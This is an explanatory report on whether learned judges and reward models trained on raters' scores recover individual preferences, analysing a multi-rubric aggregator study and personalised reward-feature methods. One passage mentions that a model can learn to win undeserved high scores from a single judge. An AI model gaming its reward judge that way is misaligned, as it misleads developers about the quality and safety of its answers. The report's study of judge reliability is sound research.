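# Whether learned judges of AI outputs recover individual raters' preferences

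## Learned judges and what it means to recover a rater's preferences

A learned judge is a model trained on people's scores or choices to score the outputs of AI systems. Developers of language models use such judges chiefly in training. The language model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and a run often takes thousands or millions of batches of answers, according to the RLHF Book, a textbook on the subject. That is too many for any panel of people to read. Developers can also use a judge after training to rank several answers to a prompt, so that the user sees only the top-ranked one.

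Some outputs need no judge because a program can check them, as with a sum or a piece of code that comes with tests. A poem can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and that collecting them is practical because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But a single number then has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the effects of the screen layout and the culture of the rater (the person who supplies the scores or choices). Raters also differ from one another, so a judge that predicts people in general quite well may not predict any individual rater.

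### From a rater's scores to a judge

The simplest automatic scorer involves no rater. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. A rubric judge is a language model with such criteria in its prompt, usually for one quality. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) wrote ten rubric judges, one each for truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. Each returns a number from 0 to 4. The truthfulness judge's instructions cap the score at 0.9 if even one core claim is demonstrably false.

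The next step uses a rater's scores to train a small model, the aggregator. Suppose the rater and the ten rubric judges score the same few hundred answers. The aggregator learns to predict the rater's score for each answer from the judges' ten scores, minimizing its average squared error. The text of the answers is not part of its input. If the rater rewards clear, short answers and hardly minds errors, the aggregator's output will depend strongly on the clarity and conciseness scores and only weakly on the truthfulness score. Researchers call the scores that a judge is trained to predict the "ground truth", but this means only the training target, which may be one person's scores or an average over several people's. Sprejer and colleagues used scores from personas, which are language models told to score as a child, a professor or a chief executive might.

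The same problem also arises outside AI. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how hotel guests combine marks for rooms and location into an overall rating, and how peer reviewers combine marks for soundness and contribution into a recommendation. They assume only that a better mark on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and prove that for some rules of this kind, fitted linear and additive models do as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. An aggregator that fails to recover a rater's preferences may therefore have too simple a form, in which case more scores from the same rater would not help.

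A reward model does read the text. It is usually a language model with a last layer that puts out a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, so something has to connect a choice to a pair of numbers. Nearly everyone uses the rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

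Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the probability that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. The size of a difference reflects how consistently the rater chooses. If a rater picks the shorter of two comparable answers six times in ten, the shorter answer's reward ends up about 0.41 higher.

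Suppose that wavering rater is replaced by ten consistent ones, six who always prefer the shorter answer and four who always prefer the longer. A single reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives the same gap of 0.41, because the formula doesn't include which rater made each choice. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) refer to this defect in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* when they write that a reward model with one output collapses the preferences of diverse users.

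### The question of July 2025

José Faustino, one of the team behind the ten-rubric aggregator, raised this question in July 2025 in an earlier write-up of the project. The team had started the work at a 48-hour hackathon and trained its first aggregators on a mixture of personas, picking one at random for each answer. Faustino wrote that they had yet to test whether an aggregator trained on one person's scores can learn that person's preferences, whether it would also learn any "bad non-safety preferences" or be robust to them, and whether one bad rater among several could poison the model.

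The middle question is ambiguous. "Bad non-safety preferences" can mean bad preferences about matters other than safety, such as a liking for flattery or padding, or preferences that disregard safety, such as giving full marks to dangerous instructions if they are well written. Faustino's write-up lends some support to each reading. Its plots sort the rubric judges into "non-safety" features (relevance, reasoning, conciseness, style) and "safety-related" ones (harmlessness, privacy, bias), which fits the first. But the next experiment on the list involves a hypothetical rubric that tells a judge to disregard safety entirely, which fits the second.

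From here on, a non-safety preference is a preference about anything other than whether an output is harmful. Raters who disregard safety are a separate topic, which this report discusses where researchers have collected evidence about them. An unwanted preference is one that appears in the scores even though the developer, the people affected, or the rater on reflection would not want the judge to apply it.

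The first two questions are in tension. Training rewards a judge for matching the rater's scores, and neither the squared error nor the Bradley–Terry rule distinguishes the tastes a developer hopes to capture from those the developer would rather leave out. If a judge copies a person faithfully, then by default we should expect it to copy the person's taste for flattery too, unless the form of the judge or the choice of data prevents this.

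### Measuring fit

How well a judge predicts a rater has to be measured on held-out data, which played no part in training, because a flexible judge can memorise its training data. Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe, an earlier method for giving each user a personal reward model, on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI answers. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but 61% of the held-out ones. Their own method was the better judge because it predicted 67% of the held-out choices, even though it predicted only 72.5% of the training ones.

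Those percentages are pairwise accuracies. Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the judge gives the higher reward to the answer that the rater chose, and a coin toss gets 50%. For numerical scores the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the rater's scores that the judge explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the rater's mean score)

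An R² of 1 means the judge predicts the rater's scores perfectly. An R² of 0 means it does only as well as always predicting the rater's mean score, and a negative R² means it does worse.

Neither measure can reach its maximum with human raters, because people who score the same answer twice often give it different scores, and no judge can predict the random variation. The best result any judge could achieve is called the noise ceiling. For example, under the Bradley–Terry rule, a rater choosing between two answers whose rewards differ by 1 picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, so even a perfect judge can predict only 73% of choices on such pairs.

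A judge can predict a rater's choice better than the rater's own repeated choice does, because the repeated choice adds noise and the judge's prediction does not. A rater who faces that same pair twice will choose the same answer only about 61% of the time. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found this pattern in judgments of faces. Predictions from a model of each individual correlated at 0.338 with that person's held-out judgments, while two halves of the person's own earlier judgments correlated at 0.309 with each other.

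Many published ceilings are not ceilings for one person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two common estimates. One is the average correlation between each rater and the mean of all the others, which marks the level of a typical human. The other is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the averaged ratings that comes from a common signal. Both measure against the group's average, so a rater's stable personal taste counts as noise, along with their random errors. That is reasonable if the judge is meant to predict the group, but it can't show whether the judge has learned one particular person's preferences.

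### Why a good fit is not enough

*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* divides the variance in face ratings into three parts: one belongs to the face and is common to all raters, one belongs to the rater (some people rate every face high), and one belongs to the pairing of a particular rater with a particular face. The last part includes both taste and noise, which *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* separates by having people rate the same faces twice. For dominance, a person's two rounds of ratings correlated at 0.62, while two different people's ratings correlated at only 0.37, so private taste was considerable. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so there was little private taste.

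Take a rater of AI answers and divide the variance of that rater's scores in the same spirit, with invented numbers. Shared preference, the part that other raters have in common, accounts for 0.55. Individual preference, the stable part that departs from what raters share, accounts for 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is noise. Assume that the parts are independent of one another and that all raters use the scale alike. Three idealised judges then do as follows on this rater's new scores:

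| Judge | Variance left unexplained | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Captures only the shared preference | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Perfect judge of this rater | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perfect judge of another rater | 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.40 |

The middle row is the noise ceiling. The bottom row depends on the assumption that the other rater's individual taste is as large as this rater's and unrelated to it. The judge in that row misses this rater's taste and adds the other rater's, so 0.15 counts against it twice.

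Suppose a researcher trains a judge on this rater's scores alone and reports a held-out R² of 0.55. That is nearly four fifths of the ceiling and would pass for a success, yet the judge may have captured only what is true of every rater. A good fit alone therefore does not show that the judge has recovered this rater's preferences. Averaging across raters makes the problem worse. In the mean of ten such raters, the combined variance from individual tastes and noise shrinks to 0.045, and a judge that captures only the shared preference reaches an R² of 0.92.

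*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on questions whose right answers depend on individual users' stated needs. Models with no information about the user still pick the right answer 70–75% of the time, because personal criteria overlap with things nearly everybody wants, such as a clear structure.

### Tests of recovery

A learned judge has recovered a rater's preferences when it predicts that rater's new scores better than a shared judge or another rater's judge does. Researchers test this in several ways, and some results rule out considerably more alternative explanations than others.

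Predicting a rater's new scores at all is the weakest evidence that a judge has recovered their individual preferences, because the judge can also use preferences that raters share or the rater's habits with the scale. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed a language model some of a rater's earlier judgments and had it predict further ones, with "neutral" as a permitted verdict. Averaged over their settings, the model had no reliable advantage over a rule that always predicts the rater's most frequent verdict. If a rater says "neutral" half the time, that rule matches them half the time without any information about what they like.

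A judge fitted to one rater should beat a shared judge, which scores 0.55 in the worked example. Eldagla and colleagues build this comparison into their model. Each user's weights are the sum of a population part and a personal deviation, so setting every deviation to zero shows how much accuracy the personal part contributes. They also checked that the method can detect personal tastes, using a simulated population whose members had contradictory tastes by design. A single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while the user's own direction predicted 91%. Higashi applied a harder version of the comparison to people who were absent from training, estimating each person's taste from a handful of judgments. Real gains can still be small. For attractiveness ratings, using 20 ratings from the person raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.622.

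How much a shared judge misses depends on how raters differ. For faces, Higashi found that people mostly weigh the same qualities more or less heavily. For artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population on the scale from abstract to figurative, so a shared judge gets the direction of their preference wrong.

A personal judge may beat a shared judge for reasons unrelated to whose scores it used. Examples in a prompt, for instance, might improve a language model's performance on the task whoever supplied them. Comparing the personal judge with another rater's judge tests for this, because the method and the amount of data stay fixed and only the rater changes. When He and colleagues made this comparison, accuracy on harmlessness judgments was 47.7% with the rater's own examples and 45.0% with other raters' examples. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%.

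The swap is easier to pass than a comparison with the shared judge. In the worked example, another rater's judge gets an R² of 0.40, so a judge with an R² of 0.50 passes the swap but is still worse than the shared judge, because its added noise outweighs the individual preference it has learned. The swap also overstates how much individual preference a judge has captured. A perfect judge leads another rater's judge by 0.30, twice the size of the individual preference it has captured. A successful swap is good evidence that individual information is present, but a comparison with the shared judge is needed to show whether that information is worth having, so a careful study reports both.

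Identifying a rater among many people is a harder test than distinguishing them from one other person. Eldagla and colleagues simulate their users, so they know each user's true taste and can count how many users have a recovered direction closer to their own true taste than to anyone else's. With 60 users, chance is one in 60. The count also depends on how distinct the users are, and a high rate may only mean that they are easy to tell apart, so the study also compares methods at a fixed degree of separation. For real people, the true taste is unknown. The closest equivalent in Higashi's study is a stability check, in which two estimates of the same person's profile, from separate sets of face judgments, agreed with an intraclass correlation of 0.77.

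The most demanding test looks only at the items on which the rater disagrees with the majority. He and colleagues call it decisive because a judge that always predicts the consensus would score zero. Their raters departed from the majority verdict on 20% of the harmlessness items and 23% of the helpfulness items, and the language model matched the rater's exact verdict on 37% and 36% of those. These rates are only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing blindly among the three possible verdicts. They also found that the model's departures from the majority tended to fall on the same items as the rater's, and in the same direction, which is better evidence that the model recovered individual preferences.

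Noise has the largest effect on these items. In the worked example, the rater's departures from the shared standard have a variance of 0.45, of which only 0.15 would recur if the rater scored everything again, so even a perfect judge could explain only a third of that variance. He and colleagues did not have their raters repeat any judgments after a delay, so we can't tell how close 37% is to the best possible result.

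## The experiment that trained a judge on simulated raters

Faustino's July 2025 question came out of a project with two versions. Faustino, Avalos, Sprejer and Augusto Bernardi built the first at a hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran with the company Martian. Jacob Haimes and Narmeen Oozeer later joined them, and in October 2025 the six published a revised version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

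The hackathon's theme was a design in which many small specialised models replace one large one, and a router sends each prompt to whichever model the judges rate best for it. Faustino gives two reasons for using several judges: a model can learn to get undeserved high scores from a single judge, and the biases of many independent judges should roughly cancel out. But the judges' scores then have to be combined. If the highest score were used, one faulty judge could cause an unsafe answer to be accepted. Averaging is safer, but it gives conciseness the same weight for a chief executive as for a novelist. The team therefore trained an aggregator to combine the scores.

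### Answers, personas and rubric judges

The answers come from *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B, so the answers differ a good deal in quality. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The hackathon team sampled 10,000 of the answers and ignored GPT-4's scores. The later study used 2,000 answers and included GPT-4's scores in one comparison.

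Each persona is the language model Llama 3.1 405B with a prompt that names a character and describes it in a line or so. The prompt asks the model to rate how much the character personally likes the answer, using a whole number from 0 to 10. It tells the model to use its own taste, not a rubric. The hackathon used eight personas, and the paper used fourteen.

The ten rubric judges score the same answers to one decimal place, without knowing which persona is rating. The team trains the aggregator on 1,600 of the answers (80%) and tests it on the other 400.

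In the main experiment, as at the hackathon, one randomly chosen persona scores each answer. The paper's appendix instead describes the training target as the average of all the personas' scores. The main text treats that average as a separate condition with a much higher R², so the headline results probably come from the random draw.

### A sum of curves and a small network

The first of the two aggregators is a generalized additive model, or GAM. It predicts the rater's score as a constant plus one curve for each rubric judge:

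predicted score = b + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀)

For example, x₁ might be the truthfulness judge's score, and s₁ the curve that turns it into points gained or lost. Each curve is a spline, a weighted sum of a few overlapping bumps (between 5 and 10 in this study), with a penalty on wiggles to keep it smooth. The team tried different numbers of bumps and penalty strengths, and got the best results with few bumps and a strong penalty, so the best-performing curves were probably fairly simple.

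The GAM adds up a separate contribution from each of the ten scores, so a given improvement in clarity raises the total by the same number of points whatever the other nine scores are. It therefore can't represent a rater who likes clear writing only when the content is true, or one who gives every dangerous answer a zero.

The second aggregator is a neural network with one hidden layer, and it can represent such tastes. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the ten scores and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The hackathon network had 16 hidden units, and the later networks had between 32 and 128.

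The GAM's advantage is that people can look at its curves. The usual way to draw them, which also works for models that don't simply add, is partial dependence:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = average of f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) over the answers

The partial dependence for clarity at 1.0 is the average prediction when every answer's clarity score is set to 1.0 and the other nine scores (x₋ⱼ) stay as they are. Repeating this at 1.1, 1.2 and so on gives the partial dependence curve. In a GAM, the other nine curves contribute the same average each time, so the partial dependence curve for clarity is the clarity curve shifted up or down.

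### What the aggregators gained over an average

On the hackathon data, the network had an R² of 0.57, the GAM 0.56, and a plain average of the ten rubric scores 0.24. The network's mean squared error was 3.06, so its predictions were typically off by about 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. Always predicting the mean score would typically be off by about 2.7 points.

The paper has more baselines. All of these figures are for mixed personas:

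| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single rubric judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten rubric judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on the average | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues put the gain from learning at about 15%, from 0.498 to roughly 0.575. Much of that gain doesn't depend on which qualities the personas value. The rescaled average is the average multiplied by 2.5. Linear regression on the average still weighs all ten rubric judges equally, but it can learn how harsh or generous the personas are and how widely they spread their scores, and it closes more than half of the gap. The remaining 0.034 comes from what the better aggregator learned about the relative importance of truthfulness, clarity and the other qualities, plus any bends in the curves.

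The paper gives no error bars for these results, so it's hard to say how reliable the 0.034 gain is. With 400 test answers, chance alone could easily move an R² of this size by 0.03. Comparing two predictors on the same answers is more precise than that, so the gain may well be real, but the 0.003 difference between the GAM and the network is too small to mean anything. Their near tie is only a weak hint that tastes of the "only if it's true" kind played little part in these scores, since random switching between fourteen personas would hide such a pattern in noise.

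The team then changed the ground truth and kept the rest of the design:

| Ground truth | R² |
|---|---|
| One random persona per answer | 0.575 |
| Child persona only (the lowest) | 0.442 |
| Student persona only (the highest) | 0.693 |
| GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback | 0.625 |
| Average of all fourteen personas | 0.695 |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the diversity of preferences limits performance more than the quality of the aggregation does. The numbers in the table allow a rough check. If the GAM explains the same amount of variance whether it is trained on random personas or on their average, the average must have about 0.575 / 0.695 = 0.83 of the variance of the individual scores. Averaging fourteen personas keeps the variance they share and divides the rest by fourteen, so the shared variance must be about 0.81 of the total. Individual taste, differences in leniency and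 noise make up the other 0.19.

The GAM left 0.425 of the variance in the mixed scores unexplained. By this estimate, 0.19 of that comes from differences between the personas and from noise, and the other 0.24 or so comes from preferences that the personas share but the aggregator misses. The ten rubrics may leave out something that nearly every persona likes, or the rubric judges may apply them too inconsistently. Either way, differences between the personas don't seem to be the main limit on how well the aggregator predicts the scores.

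This estimate is less reliable because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. An appendix figure gives a correlation of 0.62 between the average rubric score and the ground truth for mixed personas. Squaring that gives 0.38, the highest R² a linear fit on the average could reach in the same data, yet the paper reports 0.544 for such a fit. For GPT-4's scores the correlation is 0.89, so a linear fit should reach 0.79, well above the full aggregator's 0.625. The figure and the main results presumably come from different samples or different processing.

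### One persona at a time

The study's single-persona runs come closest to answering Faustino's first question, about learning one person's preferences. An R² of 0.693 for the Student shows that ten rubric scores contain a lot of information about the Student's scores. But predicting a rater's scores is the weakest test of recovery, and if the personas share about four fifths of their variance, a judge could predict one persona's scores fairly well using only what the personas have in common.

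The mixed-persona result also gives little sign that training on one persona helps much. It is 0.575, almost exactly halfway between the results for the Child and the Student. If aggregators were learning much about individual taste, most single-persona runs should clearly beat the mixed run, but the text reports only those two extremes.

The Child does much worse than the Student, and the gap of 0.25 is too large to be an accident of sampling. Sprejer and colleagues conjecture that it "likely reflects differences in rating consistency rather than preference content". Having each persona score the same answers twice would have tested this and given a noise ceiling for each one, but they report no repeat scoring.

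Some evidence suggests that consistency is not the main factor. The authors describe GPT-4's scores as consistent because they come from a single model, and each of the four qualities GPT-4 scored has its own rubric judge. If consistency were the main factor, GPT-4 should be at or near the top of the table, but it is well below the Student.

The gap could equally come from what each rater prefers. The Student is described as wanting step-by-step explanations and examples, and the explanatory depth rubric covers both. The Child wants fun explanations and encouraging language. No rubric judge scores encouragement, and the closest match for fun is a phrase about engaging presentation in the creativity rubric, so the aggregator has little input from which to learn these preferences. The Child may also give most answers similar scores, which would lower its R² even if the typical prediction error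 were the same as for other raters.

The paper's main text reports no test of whether a judge trained on one persona's ratings predicts another's. Such a test would need no new ratings, because computing the average persona score already required all fourteen personas to rate every answer. The team could train a judge on each persona's ratings and test it on those of all fourteen, correcting for leniency.

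### Raters who misuse the scale

To test the effect of unreliable raters, the team replaced a growing share of the personas with distorted versions and retrained the aggregators. One distortion moved every rating up or down by as much as 2 points. A second added random errors of about 3 points either way. The third imitated raters who avoid strong verdicts by compressing the 0–10 scale to 2–8.

Sprejer and colleagues describe the aggregators' tolerance for random errors differently in two parts of the paper. In the text, they write that R² stays above 0.50 even when 30% of the personas are distorted. In the figure caption, they write that performance is stable up to 15% and that the system does reasonably well up to 20% contamination. Both could be true if R² starts to fall at 15% and is still above 0.50 at 30%. But a developer who wants to know how many careless raters are too many would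 get a different number from each.

Shifted and squeezed ratings did more damage, with R² falling below 0.40 once half the personas were distorted. This is surprising for the squeeze, which turns a score of y into 2 + 0.6y. If half the personas do that, an aggregator should learn to predict about 0.8y + 1 instead of y, an error of at most one point. Given the spread of scores from the hackathon, that should lower an R² of 0.575 by well under 0.1. The paper calls the squeeze the most harmful distortion but doesn't explain why, so the procedure may have changed the scores more than its description suggests.

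A bigger problem with using these results to answer Faustino's second question is that all three distortions change how a rater uses the scale, not what the rater likes. A persona that adds 2 points to every rating still ranks the answers in the same order, and a developer who uses the aggregator to pick the best of several answers would pick the same one if every rating rose by 2. R² falls anyway, because it measures the distance from the exact score. The paper lists the lack of any ranking measure among its limitations. A rater who favors flattery would add points to some answers and not to others, which changes the order, but the study has no distortion of this kind.

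The team also distorted the rubric judges by making them too harsh, too generous or too likely to score near the middle of the scale, or by shifting all their scores up or down. The plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the R² of the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable, especially the GAM's. Sprejer and colleagues explain that a learned aggregator picks up each rubric judge's calibration during training. If the truthfulness judge never scores above 2, for example, the truthfulness curve can be steeper. This explanation covers only distortions present during training. If a rubric judge drifts afterwards, the old curve will no longer fit its scores.

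These distortions also preserve each rubric judge's ranking of the answers, so no information is lost. Faustino's hypothetical rubric judge that disregards safety is a harder case. Faustino thought the aggregator might learn to treat a high score from a bad judge as a low one. That could work if the judge reliably scored worse answers higher, but a judge that merely ignores safety produces no such reversal for the aggregator to correct.

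### The flat safety curves

For the hackathon write-up, Avalos drew partial dependence curves for the GAM. Predicted ratings rose steadily with scores for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style. The curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or went up and down. The write-up interprets this as a tendency to put performance ahead of safety.

The paper reports a similar result, though it uses a different set of rubrics, with no separate judges for privacy or bias. It ranks the ten rubric judges by importance, with truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency at the top, and honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth at the bottom. The paper's conclusion describes the low rank of harmlessness as concerning for safety-critical uses.

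The ranking is weak evidence for that, because the team computed importance as one minus a p-value. The p-value here is roughly the probability of getting a curve at least this far from flat if the rubric judge's score added nothing to the other nine. A small p-value is evidence that the curve isn't flat, but it doesn't measure how steep the curve is. Suppose one rubric judge's score moves the predicted rating by 0.2 points and another's moves it by 3 points. With enough data, both p-values will be below 0.001, and both importances will round to 1. A steep curve estimated from very few answers can have a large p-value and rank last.

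The documentation of pyGAM, a software package for fitting GAMs, warns that p-values from these models are usually too low when the program also had to estimate how smooth the curves should be. That would make rubric judges look more important than they are, so it doesn't explain the low rank of harmlessness. The ranking was stable over 20 training runs, but those runs varied the model's settings. The paper doesn't mention drawing new samples of answers, so the stability may only mean that the same data give the same ranking.

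Partial dependence curves do show the size of an effect, so the hackathon plots are the better evidence. But the curves can be unreliable where data are sparse. To draw the left end of the harmlessness curve, the program sets harmlessness to a value near zero for every answer and computes the GAM's predictions. If almost no real answer scored that low, the GAM had almost no data to fit there, and we should expect a flat or wandering curve.

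UltraFeedback's answers probably vary very little in safety. Cui and colleagues state that they deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to label five preference datasets. They found that 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts ask for information, and that coding, creative writing and reasoning are also well represented. They labelled safety too, but put the results in an appendix as "low-impact". In an earlier audit, *Fixing It in Post* (2025), an automatic filter rated 97.4% and 99.1% of the samples in two other general-purpose training sets as safe. Some of the samples it rated unsafe were harmless, such as ordinary medical advice. UltraFeedback may be somewhat less safe than those two sets because it includes unfiltered answers from weak models. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target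 Margins* (2025) also lists toxicity, stereotype bias and privacy among the risks that UltraFeedback does not deal with well.

If 2% of the answers in the study were harmful, 32 of the 1,600 training answers would be harmful. Only three of the fourteen personas (the Parent, the Ethicist and the Privacy Advocate) have safety, ethics or privacy as their main concern. With personas assigned at random, those three would have rated about seven of the 32. Seven answers are too few to fit a reliable curve, however strongly those personas felt.

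The harmlessness rubric gives 3.0 to 3.9 to answers with no safety problems and 4.0 to those that also anticipate risks. Answers with clumsy refusals or excessive apologies get 2.0 to 2.9. Among ordinary answers, the harmlessness score therefore mostly measures how gracefully an answer handles caution. A persona could be indifferent to that and still be appalled by instructions for making a weapon.

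The flat curves could therefore mean either that the personas didn't mind harm or that the answers contained hardly any. The paper doesn't report the distribution of harmlessness scores, which would have been the obvious first check. A proper test needs answers that differ in safety. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a dataset built for this purpose, UltraSafety, with about 3,000 harmful instructions and 830 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). Its answers come from models with differing levels of safety, and GPT-4 marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If the team mixed some of these answers into the training data and the curve stayed flat, there would be much stronger grounds for the worry about priorities.

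Whatever the cause, the aggregator is not safe to rely on. If its harmlessness curve is flat, it will give a high score to a dangerous answer that is clear, accurate and does what the user asked. A developer who trained it on tame prompts and then used it on all prompts could not detect this from the R².

### Fourteen respectable tastes

Faustino had asked whether an aggregator would learn a rater's bad preferences. Testing that requires a rater who has them, and none of the fourteen personas described in the paper's appendix appears to. The Professor wants rigour and sound argument, and the Chief Executive wants brevity and clear action. The Data Scientist, the Engineer, the Skeptic and the Lawyer all care about precision or evidence. The Non-native Speaker wants plain words without idioms, the Therapist wants empathy, and the Novelist wants vivid description. The other five are the Student,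 the Child and three personas concerned with safety, ethics and privacy.

None of the fourteen personas was designed to have an unwanted preference, such as liking to be told it is right, preferring a long answer because it is long, or rating an answer higher for repeating a stereotype. The closest are the Child's liking for encouragement and the Novelist's liking for description. These could become a taste for flattery and for padding, but they are reasonable preferences for those readers. The personas mostly disagree about which virtues matter most, which fits the estimate that they share about four fifths of their variance.

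Neither version of the study therefore tested the second question. The third, about one bad rater among several, also went untested because the distorted personas in the contamination tests had the same tastes as the originals. An experiment to test the second question would be easy to run: write a fifteenth persona that loves flattery, train an aggregator on its scores alone, and see whether flattering answers gain points on new prompts. Mixing that persona in with the other fourteen would test the third question, with about 7% of the training scores coming from a bad rater. The results would depend partly on the rubrics, since an aggregator can learn to reward flattery only if flattery affects the ten scores.

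The personas may also have unintended preferences. All fourteen are the same language model, and Cui and colleagues caution that language models acting as raters can favour certain lengths, styles or positions of an answer. If the rubric judges share these preferences, the aggregator will predict them easily and the R² will go up. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and the lack of human scores to check against. A researcher continuing the project still lists a comparison with human annotations as future work in *interpretable multi llm judge system for alignment evaluation*, an undated request on the funding site Manifund.

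## The case that one person's scores are enough

The single-persona aggregators each learned from about 1,600 scored answers, far more than most people would be willing to score. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate reward model for each user would typically need thousands of choices from that user. But researchers who build personalised reward models argue that a few dozen choices from a user can be enough, because a judge can first learn most of what it needs from other people.

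A shared reward model doesn't account for who made each choice. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always choosing the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, and varying the choice disappoints everyone about half the time.

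### Shared features and personal weights

The central idea is that people care about much the same qualities but weigh them differently. If so, a program can learn the qualities from everyone's choices, and a new person only has to supply a short list of weights:

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_u = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r_u is the reward that user u's judge gives the answer. Each of the d features φ₁ to φ_d measures some quality of the answer and is the same for all users. The weights w_u are specific to user u, and a negative weight means the user dislikes that quality. The Bradley–Terry rule then applies as in an ordinary reward model. Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues each proposed essentially this model in 2025, though the last group's paper, *LoRe*, doesn't allow negative weights.

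To see how a few choices can pin down a rater, suppose there are only two features, brevity and warmth, and a new rater makes four choices:

| First answer compared with the second | Rater picks | Implication, if the rater never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point briefer, equally warm | First | Brevity has a positive weight |
| Equally brief, 1 point warmer | First | Warmth has a positive weight |
| 1 point briefer, 1 point colder | First | Brevity weighs more than warmth |
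| 1 point briefer, 2 points colder | Second | Brevity weighs less than twice as much as warmth |

The weight on brevity must therefore be between one and two times the weight on warmth. Real raters make mistakes, so the program instead looks for the weights that make the four choices most probable. It also needs a penalty on large weights, because these choices are perfectly consistent and doubling both weights would otherwise always make them more probable. With a mild penalty (0.05 times the sum of the squared weights), the best fit is about 2.4 for brevity and 1.9 for warmth. If an answer is 2 points briefer and 1 point colder than its rival, this judge predicts that the rater will pick it 95% of the time.

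Four choices still leave a lot of doubt. Under the fitted weights, the rater had a 37% chance of choosing the other way on the third pair, and that one change would have put warmth ahead of brevity. To reduce the doubt, Shenfeld and colleagues follow each choice by asking about the pair of answers whose difference in reward is most uncertain, given what they know about the weights so far. They estimate that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

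### How Barreto and colleagues learn the features

The model learns its features from raters' choices, so nobody has to specify ones like "brevity" and "warmth". Barreto and colleagues start from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, and replace its last layer with one that outputs d numbers, the features. Each training rater also gets a list of d weights. For every recorded choice, the program multiplies the features of the two answers by that rater's weights and applies the Bradley–Terry rule. It then adjusts both the network and the weights to make the choice more probable. The only extra information needed is an anonymous label for the rater who made each choice. Raters don't have to explain what they like, which people often can't do.

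For a new rater, Shenfeld and colleagues freeze the network and fit only the weights. This is logistic regression, a standard problem with no false optima where the program could get stuck. Learning the features and weights together is harder. They found that the results varied a lot with the random starting point, so they start from a rough factorisation of the whole table of users and choices. With too many features, the network can in effect learn a separate reward model for each training rater, and those features are then not useful for predicting a new rater's choices.

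Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use. For example, one feature might be brevity and another warmth. But the same rewards can come from different features. Weights of 2.4 on brevity and 1.9 on warmth give exactly the same rewards as weights of 2.15 on their sum and 0.25 on their difference (brevity minus warmth). Nobody can tell from choices alone which pair of features is the real one, so a developer who wants to know what a rater likes has to look at the whole weighted sum.

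### More raters or more choices from each

Barreto and colleagues also analyse what kind of training data is best. For a given judge, they bound the gap between its average loss on the training choices and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who make n choices each, the bound is:

gap ≤ (1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

W is how much the judge's loss varies across one rater's choices, and B is how much its average loss varies across raters. The constant g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Adding raters shrinks the whole gap towards zero, but adding choices per rater shrinks only W/n, so some of the gap remains however many choices each rater makes.

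The difference can be large. This example uses invented values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B on a loss scaled from 0 to 1, with δ at 5% and a budget of 10,000 choices. The bound is 0.043 if 100 raters make 100 choices each, and 0.006 if 10,000 raters make one choice each.

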